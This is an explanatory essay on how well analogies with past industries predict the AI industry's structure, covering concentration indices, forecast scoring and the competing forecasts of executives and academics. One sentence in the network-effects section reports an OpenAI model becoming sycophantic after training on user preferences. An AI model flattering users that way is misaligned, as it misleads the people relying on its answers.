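# How reliable are historical technology analogies for predicting the structure of the AI industry?

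## What a forecast by analogy is and how industry structure is measured

A forecast by analogy is a prediction that a new case will turn out as one or more earlier cases did. Investors, executives and policy analysts often forecast the artificial intelligence (AI) industry by comparing it with older contests over databases, cloud computing, web browsers and software containers (packages that let a program run the same way on any machine). Most of these comparisons are about whether, some years from now, one firm will sell nearly all the AI models that people and businesses use, three or four firms will divide the market, or there will be many suppliers.

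Economists call the first outcome winner-take-all and the second an oligopoly. Forecasters often call the third commoditization, which means that suppliers' products become interchangeable, so price falls towards the cost of producing one more unit. But price does not depend only on the number of sellers. Two firms with identical products can compete it down, and a hundred firms with distinctive products may each keep a healthy margin. A forecaster who predicts commoditization should therefore say whether the prediction concerns the number of sellers or the price.

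### Consolidation and standardization

Comparisons with the past tend to conflate consolidation, in which a market's sales become concentrated in fewer firms, with standardization, in which competing suppliers adopt a common interface, format or protocol.

Cloud computing, the renting of computing power and storage over the internet, is a concentrated market with little standardization. Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold nearly three-quarters of the world market, according to *Unpacking the AI supply chain* (Gambacorta and Shreeti, 2025), a brief by two economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks. Each firm has kept its own interfaces, and the brief reports that restrictions in their proprietary software and "egress" fees for moving data out keep customers from leaving. USB plugs are the reverse case, because many manufacturers make cables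 and chargers to one specification and none dominates the market.

A past case can therefore be a good guide to one outcome and a poor guide to the other. For example, if every AI company adopts the same protocol, it doesn't follow that one company will win.

The word "standard" is also confusing because it can mean either a widely used product or an interface that rivals have agreed on. Gambacorta and Shreeti describe CUDA, the software programmers use with Nvidia's chips, as the industry standard. Most programmers do use it, but Nvidia owns it and bundles it with its own hardware. Rivals have not agreed on a common interface with Nvidia, so CUDA is better understood as a cause of consolidation.

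### The layers of the AI industry

The AI industry consists of several markets. *Global giants in the AI supply chain* (Frost, Rishabh and Shreeti, 2026) divides it into at least five layers: computing hardware, cloud infrastructure, data tools, models and applications. A companion paper, *The geography of AI firms* (Rishabh and Shreeti, 2026), sorts 1,246 AI-producing firms, each worth more than $500 million, into these layers. Hardware firms design, make or sell chips, servers and networking equipment. Infrastructure firms run data centres and cloud services. Model firms develop general-purpose systems, and application firms build those systems into products for customers such as hospitals, banks and law offices. Data tools matter less to the question of who sells the models, so the four layers most relevant here are chips, cloud, models and applications.

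Each layer has its own costs and obstacles to entry, so there is no reason to expect all four to have the same structure. Gambacorta and Shreeti put Nvidia's share of AI chips above 90 percent and attribute it to an early start, CUDA and the high cost of switching away. They found the model layer more open to challengers, with over 300 models on sale, but only a handful of firms produced them, and counting products is a common way to overstate competition. The application layer was more competitive still as a whole, but the leader in one narrow market within it, chatbots, had a 60 percent share in 2024. A forecast that "AI will be an oligopoly" could therefore be right about the cloud and wrong about chips.

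The boundaries between layers also move, because large firms work in several at once. Frost and colleagues read the annual filings of the big listed US technology companies and found that each operated on average in two of the five layers in the early 2000s, and more recently in three to four. When they wrote, in February 2026, model developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic sold little cloud infrastructure. By the third quarter, Anthropic had entered the top ten cloud infrastructure companies, according to data from the market tracker Synergy Research Group reported in *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026). This overlap complicates any comparison with a market whose suppliers each did one thing, because a firm that earns its profit from cloud services can keep selling models at cost long after a rival that sells only models would have to stop.

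### Measuring how concentrated a market is

Forecasters use "industry structure" to mean how many firms supply a market, how large each one is, how easily others can enter, and which layer of the industry earns the profit. Standard measures exist for the first two.

The simplest measure of industry structure is a concentration ratio, the combined market share of the largest three or four firms. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together took 67 percent of spending on cloud infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, according to CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026*. The ratio is easy to understand but does not show shifts in share among the leading firms. In the third quarter, Google's share was three points higher than a year before and Amazon's was three points lower, Haranas reported, and these changes cancel out in a three-firm ratio.

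The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) corrects for this. It is the sum of the squares of each firm's market share in percent. If one firm has 65 percent of a market, another has 15 and two others have 10 each, the HHI is 65² + 15² + 10² + 10² = 4,225 + 225 + 100 + 100 = 4,650. The index approaches zero when many small firms divide a market and reaches 10,000 when one firm holds all of it. Squaring gives large firms much more weight than small ones, so the leader in this example has 65 percent of the sales but contributes 91 percent of the index.

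Dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same HHI, which is often easier to picture. A four-firm market with an HHI of 4,650 is about as concentrated as a market of 2.2 equal-sized firms.

In the United States the index has legal weight. Under *Guideline 1* of the merger guidelines that the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issued in 2023, a market above 1,800 is highly concentrated, and the agencies presume that a merger in such a market is harmful if it raises the index by more than 100 points. A merger of firms with shares *a* and *b* raises it by 2*ab*, so if the two 10-percent firms above merged, the HHI would rise by 200, to 4,850.

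The agencies' 1982 guidelines set the threshold at 1,800, the 2010 revision raised it to 2,500, and the 2023 version returned it to 1,800. The FTC under Chairman Andrew Ferguson has since confirmed that the 2023 guidelines remain in effect. The table applies both thresholds to five invented markets.

| Market shares (percent) | Three-firm share | Four-firm share | HHI | Equal firms with the same HHI | Under the 2010 line | Under the 2023 line |
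|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65, 15, 10, 10 | 90 | 100 | 4,650 | 2.2 | highly concentrated | highly concentrated |
| 30, 30, 20, 20 | 80 | 100 | 2,600 | 3.8 | highly concentrated | highly concentrated |
| 25 each for four firms | 75 | 100 | 2,500 | 4 | moderately concentrated | highly concentrated |
| 20 each for five firms | 60 | 80 | 2,000 | 5 | moderately concentrated | highly concentrated |
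| 16.7 each for six firms | 50 | 67 | 1,667 | 6 | moderately concentrated | moderately concentrated |

The first three markets all have a four-firm share of 100 percent, but their HHIs range from 2,500 to 4,650. The markets in the third and fourth rows change category depending on which guideline is used, and so does the market for access to language models. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, calculated an HHI of 2,086 for that market in early 2026 and called it moderately concentrated, using the 2,500 threshold that the agencies had dropped more than two years earlier. Under the current threshold, the market is highly concentrated.

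The choice of what the shares measure matters even more, because different choices give different but correct values. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calculated an HHI of about 1,150 for the model layer in July 2026, a little over half of Du's figure. The calculation uses data from OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests on to many companies' models, and its users are probably more inclined than most to shop around. Akimitsu also cites an index of around 490 for 2025, based on the number of leading models that each developer released. Grouping the developers by country instead of by company gives more than 5,000.

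Data sources usually lump the smallest suppliers together as "other". Akimitsu leaves that share out of the sum of squares, as though it consisted of countless tiny firms, so the resulting index is a lower bound. If "other" made up 20 percent of a market and were actually a single company, the true index would be 400 points higher.

Neither measure shows how easily new firms can enter a market or how profitable its firms are. A market of four firms that a newcomer could join next year may have the same HHI as a market of four firms that nobody can hope to catch. Akimitsu relays the economist Carl Shapiro's warning that concentration alone is an unreliable guide to market power, since a market may also concentrate because its most efficient firms are winning customers. A forecast that AI will "end up like the cloud" usually implies something about profits as well as the number of firms, and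 the claim about profits needs separate evidence.

### Four ways of using the past

People use history in quite different ways to predict the structure of the AI industry, and how they use it affects how fully their predictions can be checked.

Most forecasts by analogy rely on a single vivid case. For example, someone might argue that AI models are like cloud computing, and since three firms ended up with most of the cloud market, three firms will end up with most of the model market. This one-step argument depends entirely on the choice of case, because the same reasoning applied to an industry with a different structure would give a different forecast.

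A more careful forecaster lists several analogies and rates how similar each one is to the new case. Suppose there are four, rated 8, 6, 3 and 3 out of 10, and that the first and third ended with a few dominant firms. Weighting by similarity gives a probability of (8 + 3) / 20, or 55 percent, that the new market will do the same. Critics can then dispute each rating separately, but the arithmetic cannot correct for a forecaster who chose the analogies with the answer already in mind.

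A reference class deals with that problem by using a rule to choose the cases. The rule might admit every new product in a given country and period that at some point had at least ten producers. The forecaster then counts how many of those markets consolidated. If 30 out of 40 did, the base rate is 75 percent, which is the starting estimate for AI before the forecaster considers what makes AI unusual. Psychologists call this taking the outside view. The method's weakness is that the estimate depends on the rule. A class of manufactured goods and a class of software products might well have different base rates, and AI models resemble both in some ways.

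The fourth approach starts from a causal theory and uses cases to illustrate or test it. Frost and colleagues reason partly in this way when they argue that AI requires large upfront investment, that the cost per unit can fall as a firm grows, and that this favours big firms. An earlier industry is relevant only because the same cause operated there. A forecaster can also use the theory to identify when a comparison should fail. For example, if an older market concentrated because customers could not move their data, and AI customers can switch models in an afternoon, the AI market might not concentrate in the same way. This approach takes more work than drawing an analogy, and the theory may be wrong.

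In practice, writers mix these approaches. An essay may be framed as a causal argument but persuade mostly through one famous example.

### What makes a forecast scorable

Any of the four can produce a prediction that someone could later mark right or wrong, but only if the forecaster supplies a measure, a threshold, a date and a probability. "AI models will go the way of the cloud" has none of these. A scorable version would be a 70 percent probability that, on 31 December 2028, the three largest sellers of access to AI models will have more than 65 percent of worldwide revenue from such sales.

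A forecast should also name the data source that will be used to judge it. Gambacorta and Shreeti published a three-firm cloud share of nearly three-quarters in July 2025, while Akimitsu gives 63 percent for that year. A forecast with a 70 percent threshold would have come true by one figure and failed by the other.

Once the date arrives, a common way to grade the forecast is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather predictions. For a yes-or-no question it is (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. If the three firms do pass 65 percent, the forecaster who said 70 percent scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. If they fall short, the score is 0.49. Someone who answers 50 percent to everything always scores 0.25. (Brier's original version adds up the squared errors for every possible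 outcome, so on a yes-or-no question its scores are twice as large.)

A single score is weak evidence of skill, because even a sensible 70 percent forecast will miss three times in ten. The average over many forecasts is informative. A forecaster whose 70 percent predictions come true 70 percent of the time will average 0.21 on them, somewhat better than the 0.25 scored by someone who always forecasts 50 percent. Forecasters can expect their best score when they state the probability they actually believe.

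An analogy without a date cannot be scored, because the formula needs a value for *o* and there is no day on which *o* becomes 0. If the market for models is still crowded in 2028, someone who compared it with an industry that consolidated can reply that it is still early, and can say the same in 2035. Theories without dates have the same defect. Frost and colleagues cite research on an industry life cycle in which fierce early competition gives way to exits and higher concentration. Du found that concentration fell between 2023 and 2026, and describes this as consistent with Steven Klepper's work on the industry life cycle. Both may be right. A theory with a competitive phase followed by a concentrated one fits a falling HHI and a rising one equally well until its author says when the first phase should end.

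## The historical comparisons used to forecast the AI industry

The best-known forecasts of the AI industry's structure come from executives whose companies would gain if their historical comparisons held. They may still be right, but their interests may help explain why one compares AI to Linux and another to cloud computing. The academics who argue from several past industries have less money at stake, but they also disagree with each other.

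### Open-source software

In April 2023 Luke Sernau, a senior engineer at Google, circulated an internal document arguing that neither Google nor OpenAI had a "moat", a lasting advantage that keeps competitors out. The research firm SemiAnalysis published the leaked text in May as *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, under the names of Dylan Patel and Ahmad (2023). Fortune (2023) identified Sernau as the author.

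Sernau's evidence was only weeks old. Meta had announced its LLaMA language model in February, and the trained parameters leaked within a week. Hobbyists began improving the model with low-rank adaptation, which stores changes in a small add-on instead of retraining the whole model. An update cost about $100 and took less than a day, and developers could stack updates. Sernau claimed outsiders were doing with $100 and 13 billion parameters what Google struggled to do with $10 million and 540 billion. At that pace, many cheap improvements would overcome a big model's head start.

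For historical evidence, Sernau compared language models with image generators. Anyone could download Stable Diffusion, and it attracted marketplaces, user interfaces and product integrations that OpenAI's closed DALL-E did not. He also pointed to the open-source software that runs the modern internet. He granted that language models might not develop the same way, but he expected open alternatives to overtake OpenAI eventually unless it changed its stance on open source. He thought few people would pay for a restricted product when a free one was about as good.

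Sernau had nothing to sell and was urging Google to publish some of its smaller models, which would have gone against its existing strategy. SemiAnalysis told readers that it disagreed with the document. Sernau also argued that Meta was the one clear winner from standardization because outsiders were building on its architecture, so Meta could use their work in its own products, much as Google does with Android and Chrome.

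Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made the open-source comparison in a July 2024 letter titled "Open Source AI is the Path Forward". In a passage quoted by IT-Online, he wrote that the big technology companies each spent heavily on their own closed version of Unix, an operating system used in high-performance computing, and that it was hard to imagine any other way of producing software that advanced. Linux, an open alternative, first won users because it was cheaper and developers could modify it, and later because it was more advanced and more secure. Zuckerberg suggested that AI would develop in the same way.

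If the comparison holds, an open model becomes the standard that most of the industry uses. The comparison doesn't predict how many companies would sell services built on that model, or how profitable they would be. Meta makes its money from advertising, so a free standard would hurt rivals that charge for their models more than it would hurt Meta. Doubters in The Star's *Mark Zuckerberg, AI's 'open source' evangelist* (2024) said Meta was giving away a powerful model because it had come late to AI and wanted to open up the field.

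In *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), Marco Taboga notes that software vendors in the 1990s feared free software would wipe out their profits, but thirty years later open and closed software both make money. Taboga is an economist at Banca d'Italia, the Italian central bank, and writes in a personal capacity.

He gives four reasons. First, open source suited organizations with strong engineers and a need to inspect or change the code, while most other buyers wanted a finished system and someone to call when it failed. Second, closed vendors moved into related businesses such as managed databases, security and consulting. Third, free components made the whole stack cheaper, so demand for it grew. Free web-server software, for example, helped create the commercial internet, whose companies then bought proprietary databases. Fourth, closed vendors adopted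 open source. Microsoft, once hostile to it, now supports Linux on its Azure cloud, and Oracle acquired the developer of MySQL, an open alternative to its main product.

Taboga concludes that open-weight models will move profits between layers of the AI industry without eliminating them. A firm that controls a bottleneck, such as distribution or the customer relationship, gains when the layers next to it get cheaper, while firms that sell only those layers lose. He cautions that open-weight models come from companies' expensive training runs rather than from volunteers, and that open-source software did hurt vendors whose core product had a free substitute.

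The history in Taboga's paper is thinly sourced, with a Wikipedia article as its only reference. It names vendors that adapted well (Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle) but doesn't count those that didn't, which by Zuckerberg's account would include the sellers of closed Unix.

### Corporate software and the cloud

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, also cites open source, but he relies more on his experience of selling software to companies. In Dwarkesh Patel's February 2025 podcast interview, *Satya Nadella — Microsoft's AGI plan & quantum breakthrough*, Nadella recalled competing with Oracle and IBM in the client-server era, when companies ran their own servers and connected desktop computers to them. That experience taught him that corporate buyers will not tolerate a single supplier. He also concluded from Windows that a closed operating system attracts an open-source counterpart, which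 keeps it in check.

For AI models, Nadella therefore expected perhaps a few closed suppliers and "definitely" an open-source alternative. He also doubted that governments would stand by while private companies took control of a technology that powerful. He limited the forecast to business customers because consumer markets can go to one winner, and he cited ChatGPT as a consumer product that had turned an early lead into an advantage. His forecast was about the number of winners. When Patel asked whether models would become commodities, as people once expected of the cloud, Nadella replied that nothing is a commodity at scale.

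In Patel's November 2025 interview, *Satya Nadella — How Microsoft is preparing for AGI*, Nadella said a company that builds models may suffer a winner's curse, because it does the hard work and is then "one copy away" from commoditization. He said a software company with plenty of data, and with the software that steers a model through a task and makes up for its mistakes, could train an open-weight model further and stop paying for a closed one.

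Nadella offered this as one side of an argument that "can be made both ways". Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis and a co-interviewer, took the other side, saying that Anthropic's gross margin on running its models (the share of revenue left after the cost of running them) had risen that year from well below 40 percent to above 60, even though there were more Chinese open models than ever.

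In the same interview Nadella compared models with databases, since companies use different kinds of database for different jobs. He said the comparison would fail if businesses everywhere used one model and it kept learning from everything they did with it, because competition between models would then be over.

Microsoft stands to gain if there are many interchangeable models, because it rents out the computing power that any model needs and sells office and coding software that uses models. Nadella was most confident that AI would create value in computing power. But cheap models would also have a downside for Microsoft, because it has invested in OpenAI, as Taboga notes, and Nadella expected to have access to OpenAI's models for another seven years.

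Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, compared the AI industry to cloud computing in Patel's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, from February 2026. He said that network effects produce monopolies like Facebook, while high costs of entry produce industries with a few firms, such as cloud computing, which has "three, maybe four" players. He expected the same in AI. A newcomer with $100 billion would still have to match everything the incumbents had learned to do, he argued, and its entry would reduce the profits that had attracted it.

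Amodei thought models differ from one another more than cloud services do, in style and in the kinds of coding or reasoning they are good at. He argued that a few independent sellers do not compete their profits down to zero, a result economists associate with Cournot competition. Patel objected that there were already three leading firms and none was making a profit.

Amodei answered with an example in round numbers. A model costs $1 billion to train, and the following year it brings in $4 billion and costs $1 billion to run, for a profit of $2 billion. The company still reports a loss because it is spending $10 billion to train the next model. Once training spending levels off, the company should report a profit. Amodei also gave an argument against his own forecast. If AI systems learn to build AI models, that ability could spread through the whole economy. He thought this would commoditize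 everything at once, but only in the distant future.

Anthropic would presumably be one of the three or four. It also raised $30 billion that month at a $380 billion valuation, according to *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026). Investors are more likely to pay that much if they expect a few model developers to stay profitable.

### Railroads, power and telecoms

Grogan reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. His paper, dated 9 March 2026, compares model developers with early electric utilities and railroads. Those companies built the infrastructure of the industrial economy, but the manufacturers, steel producers and grain traders that used it accumulated the wealth. He argues that the same is happening to model developers, with open-weight models pushing the price of access towards cost and no single winner. The forecast also supports his view that governments should want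 open-weight models that no vendor can withdraw.

Grogan and Amodei disagree most sharply about the cost of entry. Grogan cites DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model that reportedly cost under $6 million to train, as proof that the barrier was never technical. Taboga gives $5.576 million for its base model, but notes that the figure excludes earlier research and that analysts later doubted DeepSeek's cost claims.

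The utility comparison also fits Grogan's argument awkwardly. He writes that electric utilities earned a regulated margin, and many were regional monopolies. Regulators capped the profits of firms that had no competitors, whereas in his account of AI, competitors with free products undercut the firms that charge. Both lead to thin margins, but in AI only competition could do so without new laws.

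*Up the Stack* (Narayanan and Kapur, 2026) makes a similar prediction from more cases. It examines six industries that needed heavy investment in infrastructure: railroads, electricity, telecoms, commercial aviation, cloud computing and semiconductor manufacturing. Arvind Narayanan is a computer scientist at Princeton and Akash Kapur is a visiting fellow there. Neither speaks for an AI company, but Narayanan has an intellectual stake in such comparisons because his "AI as Normal Technology" project is committed to learning from past technologies.

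In the first four comparisons, the firms that built the capacity ended up with thin margins, and many failed. American railroads returned an estimated 15 percent a year on capital through 1860, while demand exceeded capacity, but many went bankrupt once capacity caught up. Telecoms capacity grew 186,000-fold in seven years in the late 1990s, prices crashed, and the sector lost about $2 trillion in market value. Airlines typically keep 2 to 4 percent of revenue as net profit.

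Cloud computing and chip fabrication remained profitable. Cloud firms already charged egress fees for moving data out, which made leaving expensive, and they then added managed services and contracts that commit customers to a level of spending. TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, gained a near-monopoly on the most advanced chips. Narayanan and Kapur conclude that companies like these keep their profits only if they come to resemble software businesses or dominate their markets.

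Narayanan and Kapur doubt that any AI lab will dominate. They expect the price of using a model to fall to roughly the cost of running it (economists call this Bertrand competition), because at least three companies have stayed at the frontier with similar models and customers can switch easily. They also calculate how much revenue it would take to make up for thin margins. At a net margin of 5 percent, recovering an investment of $4–8 trillion within five years would require $16–32 trillion of revenue a year, and the upper figure is about a quarter of world GDP.

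Labs would therefore look for profit in the layers above the models. Narayanan and Kapur's precedent is enterprise software, which has kept gross margins of 75 percent or more for decades. Products such as Claude Code are an early step. A more speculative one is an AI "digital worker" that learns so much about a company that replacing it becomes impractical. Narayanan and Kapur expect this strategy to work for the labs, but worry about what it would do to customers and competition.

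Their method is closer to a reference class than to a single analogy, and they report the cases that break the pattern. But the sample is small, and the two exceptions, cloud and chip fabrication, are both computing industries that AI depends on. If all six industries count equally, the base rate for thin margins is four in six, or 67 percent. If the two exceptions count double because they resemble AI more, it is four in eight, or 50 percent.

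Mihir Kshirsagar, who directs Princeton's technology policy clinic, blames regulation for the thin margins in railroads, electricity and telecoms. He made this argument in *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*, before his colleagues Narayanan and Kapur acknowledged it in their own essay. He agrees with them that the owners captured little of the value they created, but he doesn't attribute this to a lack of concentration. By the early 1900s, for instance, seven financial groups controlled two-thirds of American railroad mileage.

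Kshirsagar writes that three things held the owners back. Regulators eventually limited what they could charge. The owners could not see which farms or factories were getting the most from the service. A mixture of law and inexperience also kept them out of their customers' businesses. Only some of this was regulation, so "regulation, not economics" slightly overstates his claim.

He argues that none of these limits applies to the big cloud companies. No regulator caps the price of using a model, usage data can reveal which customers' applications are succeeding, and Microsoft and Google already sell applications of their own. He also puts the useful life of today's AI chips at only one to three years, so a crash, unlike the railroad and fibre busts, would not leave newcomers with cheap infrastructure that lasts for decades.

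Kshirsagar therefore warns that the gains could go to coalitions of a cloud company and a model developer, such as Microsoft with OpenAI or Amazon with Anthropic. He sees open-weight models as the main counterweight. In *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap*, Kshirsagar and Chen (2026) argue that these coalitions are using subsidized prices and capacity to embed themselves in large companies while the market for applications is still forming. They leave open whether the resulting lock-in would last if the investment proved unsustainable.

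Without price regulation, AI model companies should have thin margins if competition squeezed the older industries, but could have large ones if regulators did. Many American railroads failed after the Panic of 1873, well before the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887, and Kshirsagar himself says that effective limits took nearly two decades more. Overbuilding and competition could evidently ruin railroad investors without a regulator. But Kshirsagar's main claim is about what the surviving owners could charge after the industry consolidated, and the early bankruptcies don't settle that.

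### Where the comparisons conflict

Scholars have also used railroads to forecast a monopoly in AI. *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes this argument and rejects it. A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than several. Some economists and antitrust scholars think AI may be one because, like a railroad, it costs a lot to build and little to use. They also compare AI to social media, since more users bring more training data, which improves the model and attracts still more users. Forecasters have thus used railroads as a precedent for monopoly, for ruinous competition, and for large profits that regulators held back.

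Forecasters have also drawn different conclusions from cloud computing. Amodei thinks the AI industry will resemble it. Narayanan and Kapur treat it as an exception, with lock-in that AI labs would have to copy. Grogan contrasts the two because customers can switch AI models far more easily than cloud providers.

Consumer platforms suggest a more concentrated outcome than either the cloud or railroads in their competitive phase. The consultancy Fideres says that almost every dominant technology platform emerged within the past 25 years from a field of many entrants that shrank to one or two. It cites a 2024 prediction by Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra that generative AI will follow the same pattern. As early evidence, Fideres reports that the combined share of usage held by ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini among consumer models rose from around 85 percent in 2025 to roughly 91 percent in 2026.

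*Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) compares AI with personal computers mainly to forecast standardization. It attributes the PC industry's division into competing specialists to shared interfaces: the x86 instruction set for processors, PCI for connections inside the machine and USB for connections outside it. The AI counterparts would be the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which lets AI agents communicate with outside tools, and Agent2Agent (A2A), which lets them communicate with one another. The paper predicts that integrated companies will keep their advantage until such interfaces settle, after which specialization will become inevitable. The best profits would go to the software that runs agents, which would hold the position that Microsoft's and Apple's operating systems held in PCs. Narayanan and Kapur expect nearly the opposite, with labs spreading into more layers, but both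 works predict that models themselves will tend towards being a commodity.

Some of these disagreements are smaller than they look, because the forecasters are answering different questions. Amodei, like Narayanan and Kapur, expects several labs to stay at the frontier. He disagrees with them about profit because they differ on whether customers regard Claude, GPT and Gemini as different products. Nadella's February forecast about the number of suppliers is compatible with either view.

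Other pairs of forecasts contradict each other. Nadella expects business buyers to reject a single supplier, but the natural-monopoly forecast requires them to accept one. Sernau expected open models to eclipse closed ones, while Taboga expects closed models to prosper alongside them.

### The forecasts in scorable form

None of these forecasters gave a probability for their predicted structure, and most gave no date. The table adds a measure, a threshold and a date for each prediction, but Brier scores cannot be calculated without probabilities. The thresholds are judgement calls, and the forecasters could reasonably object to them.

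The dates follow the pace that each forecaster implied. Sernau described changes that took weeks, and Grogan wrote that the shift had already happened, so their claims have the earliest dates. Narayanan and Kapur describe the industry after spending on training slows, which calls for a later date. In the table, "model revenue" means everything that customers worldwide pay to use AI models during the year, whoever runs them. Tokens are the pieces of text that models process, and sellers usually bill by the token.

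| Forecast | Past case | Scorable claim | Judged at the end of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sernau, April 2023 | Stable Diffusion and DALL-E | Closed models take less than half of model revenue | 2026 |
| Grogan, March 2026 | Electric utilities and railroads | No developer takes more than half of model revenue, and developers' gross margin on selling access is below 20 percent | 2026 |
| Zuckerberg, July 2024 | Linux and Unix | One family of open-weight models, including adapted versions, processes more than half of all tokens | 2028 |
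| Nadella, February 2025 | Oracle, IBM and Windows | No developer takes more than half of business spending on models, and open-weight models take at least 10 percent | 2028 |
| Nadella, November 2025 (one side of his argument) | Databases | Closed models cost at most 25 percent more than open-weight models with equal benchmark scores | 2028 |
| Taboga, October 2026 | Open-source software since the 1990s | Closed models earn more than they did in 2026, and open-weight models process at least a third of tokens | 2028 |
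| Fideres, 2026 | Digital platforms | Two chatbots account for more than 80 percent of consumer use | 2028 |
| Natural-monopoly argument that Goldstein and Salib reject, 2026 | Railroads and social media | One developer takes more than 70 percent of model revenue | 2030 |
| Amodei, February 2026 | Cloud computing | Three or four developers take at least 80 percent of model revenue, none takes more than half, and each reports an operating profit | 2030 |
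| Narayanan and Kapur, July 2026 | Six capital-heavy industries | The three largest labs' gross margin on access sold by the token is below 20 percent, and most of their revenue comes from products and services | 2030 |
| Kshirsagar, before July 2026 | Railroads, electricity and telecoms, as a contrast | Cloud companies and their partner labs take more than half of spending on AI applications | 2030 |
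| *Model-Native Computing Architecture*, June 2026 | Personal-computer interfaces | The five largest developers support one agent protocol, and the big US technology companies operate on average in fewer than three of the industry's five layers | 2030 |

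## What economic theory says about when a comparison carries over

A comparison between AI and an older industry is useful only to the extent that the same causes shape both. Three firms sell most of the world's cloud computing, partly because data centres are expensive to build and customers find it expensive to leave. Anyone who expects the market for AI models to become similarly concentrated is assuming that at least one of those causes also operates in AI, and should say which. Railroads had high building costs, too much capacity and, later, price regulators, so forecasters have been able to cite them as a precedent for monopoly, ruinous competition and capped profits.

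Economists usually explain an industry's structure by network effects, the fixed cost of entry, switching costs, multihoming (customers using several competing products at once), differences between products, and regulation. In AI, these can differ between applications and the models underneath them. The OECD's policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026) lists network effects, switching costs and lock-in as features of AI applications. For the models, it lists high fixed costs, economies of scale, reputation, feedback from user data, and AI that improves itself. Comparing an AI lab with Facebook may therefore work well for a chatbot but poorly for the model that powers it.

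### Network effects

A product has a network effect if it becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. Social networks often end up with one dominant firm because a better network is of little use until your friends have joined it. Korinek and Vipra (2024) argue in *Concentrating Intelligence* that AI models have much weaker network effects, since someone who uses ChatGPT gains little when another person signs up.

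More users could still have an indirect effect, because they generate more training data. Korinek and Vipra accept that this loop exists, but they don't think user data is the main reason models improve. They also cite the economist Joshua Gans, who showed that a lagging firm can benefit if extra data loses its value quickly enough.

Goldstein and Salib go further, arguing that since late 2024 labs have improved their models mainly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and training strengthens whatever led to the right ones. They say labs need engineers who can build good practice problems for this, and that user data is close to irrelevant. They add that OpenAI's trouble with a sycophantic model suggests too much training on users' preferences can make a model worse.

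Data from customers could become important again. Goldstein and Salib give the example of a model that learns an electrician's job by watching video and directing a person's hands. Narayanan and Kapur think labs could train on companies' private data and on records of AI agents at work. Companies have mostly refused to allow this, but one willing customer in each sector might be enough to start the loop. The comparison with Facebook would then be much better.

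### Switching costs and multihoming

A market with network effects can still support several firms if customers can leave easily or use more than one supplier at once (multihoming). Goldstein and Salib note that TikTok, X, Pinterest and YouTube all grew despite Facebook's enormous user base.

Companies that buy access to AI models can switch suppliers or use several at once. Narayanan and Kapur report that routing software has removed most of the work of switching, and the coding application Cursor combines models from several developers. Consumers are less likely to do either. Korinek and Vipra point out that a flat monthly fee discourages people from paying for a second chatbot, and that habit keeps many with the first. The lock-in that helped cloud companies therefore seems to be mostly absent from the model layer, for now.

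It could develop as companies learn to work with a particular AI model. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a two-period economic model of this. In the first period, a developer sets a licence fee and decides how open to be, meaning how much information, tooling and permission to give others. A company that builds applications (the "deployer") then works to adapt the AI model to its users, and the more its application is used, the easier it becomes to adapt that same AI model again. In the second period, a rival developer arrives and the deployer chooses whether to switch.

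Openness helps and hurts the developer. It makes the AI model cheaper to adapt, so the deployer uses it more and learns more about it. But the deployer can also reuse published tools and settings with the rival's model. Xu and colleagues find that the developer's best strategy depends on how strongly experience ties the deployer to it:

- If the tie is weak, the developer opens fully, charges a high fee and lets the customer go.
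- If it is moderate, the developer keeps the high fee but restricts openness so that leaving is harder.
- If it is strong, the developer cuts its fee to build up the customer's experience and can afford to open up again, though not fully.

So an open model is not good evidence that customers are free to leave. A developer might be open because it has given up on keeping them or because it is confident they will stay. This result comes from assumptions, not data, and the most important assumption is how much experience with one AI model carries over to another. When Xu and colleagues let the deployer take its experience to another model, the developer found it harder to keep the customer. If a team that has spent a year building on Claude could do as well with GPT after a week, the cloud comparison would fail.

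This also affects comparisons with Linux, because openness in AI is a business decision that a company can reverse for its next model. Meta released the weights of its Llama models through 2025, but in April 2026 it introduced Muse Spark without downloadable weights, as Xu and colleagues note. A forecast that open models will become the industry's standard therefore depends on somebody continuing to fund their training and give them away.

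### Regulation

If regulators held back profits in railroads, electricity and telecoms, as Kshirsagar argues, the thin margins in those industries are weak evidence that AI models will have thin margins too, because no regulator sets their prices. Xu and colleagues mention two laws that apply to AI developers, the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, but both require documentation and disclosure and don't set prices.

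Narayanan and Kapur respond to Kshirsagar with a theoretical argument, which is their second reason to expect thin margins. They argue that AI models are in some respects more exposed to competition than railroads were. Many railroads had local monopolies, and they sometimes colluded on prices. An AI company can serve customers almost anywhere, and cheaper models from companies just behind the leaders would make collusion difficult.

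Regulation can also change an industry without directly controlling prices. In Xu and colleagues' model, a law requiring full openness could leave a developer unable to keep its customers. The developer would then have no reason to charge a low fee to win their loyalty, so it would raise the fee. As a result, deployers might invest less in adapting the AI model, even though adapting it had become easier. Xu and colleagues call this an "openness trap". It occurs only under some conditions, and it can disappear when experience carries over between AI models.

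### The fixed cost of entry

A fixed cost is one that a firm pays however much it sells. Korinek and Vipra divide the cost of an AI model into pretraining (the large initial training run), fine-tuning for each area of use, and the much smaller cost of running it. They cite an estimate of $130 million for the computing power used to train Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023. A developer can spread this fixed cost over many customers and many uses, since the same model can edit text, check code and plan holidays.

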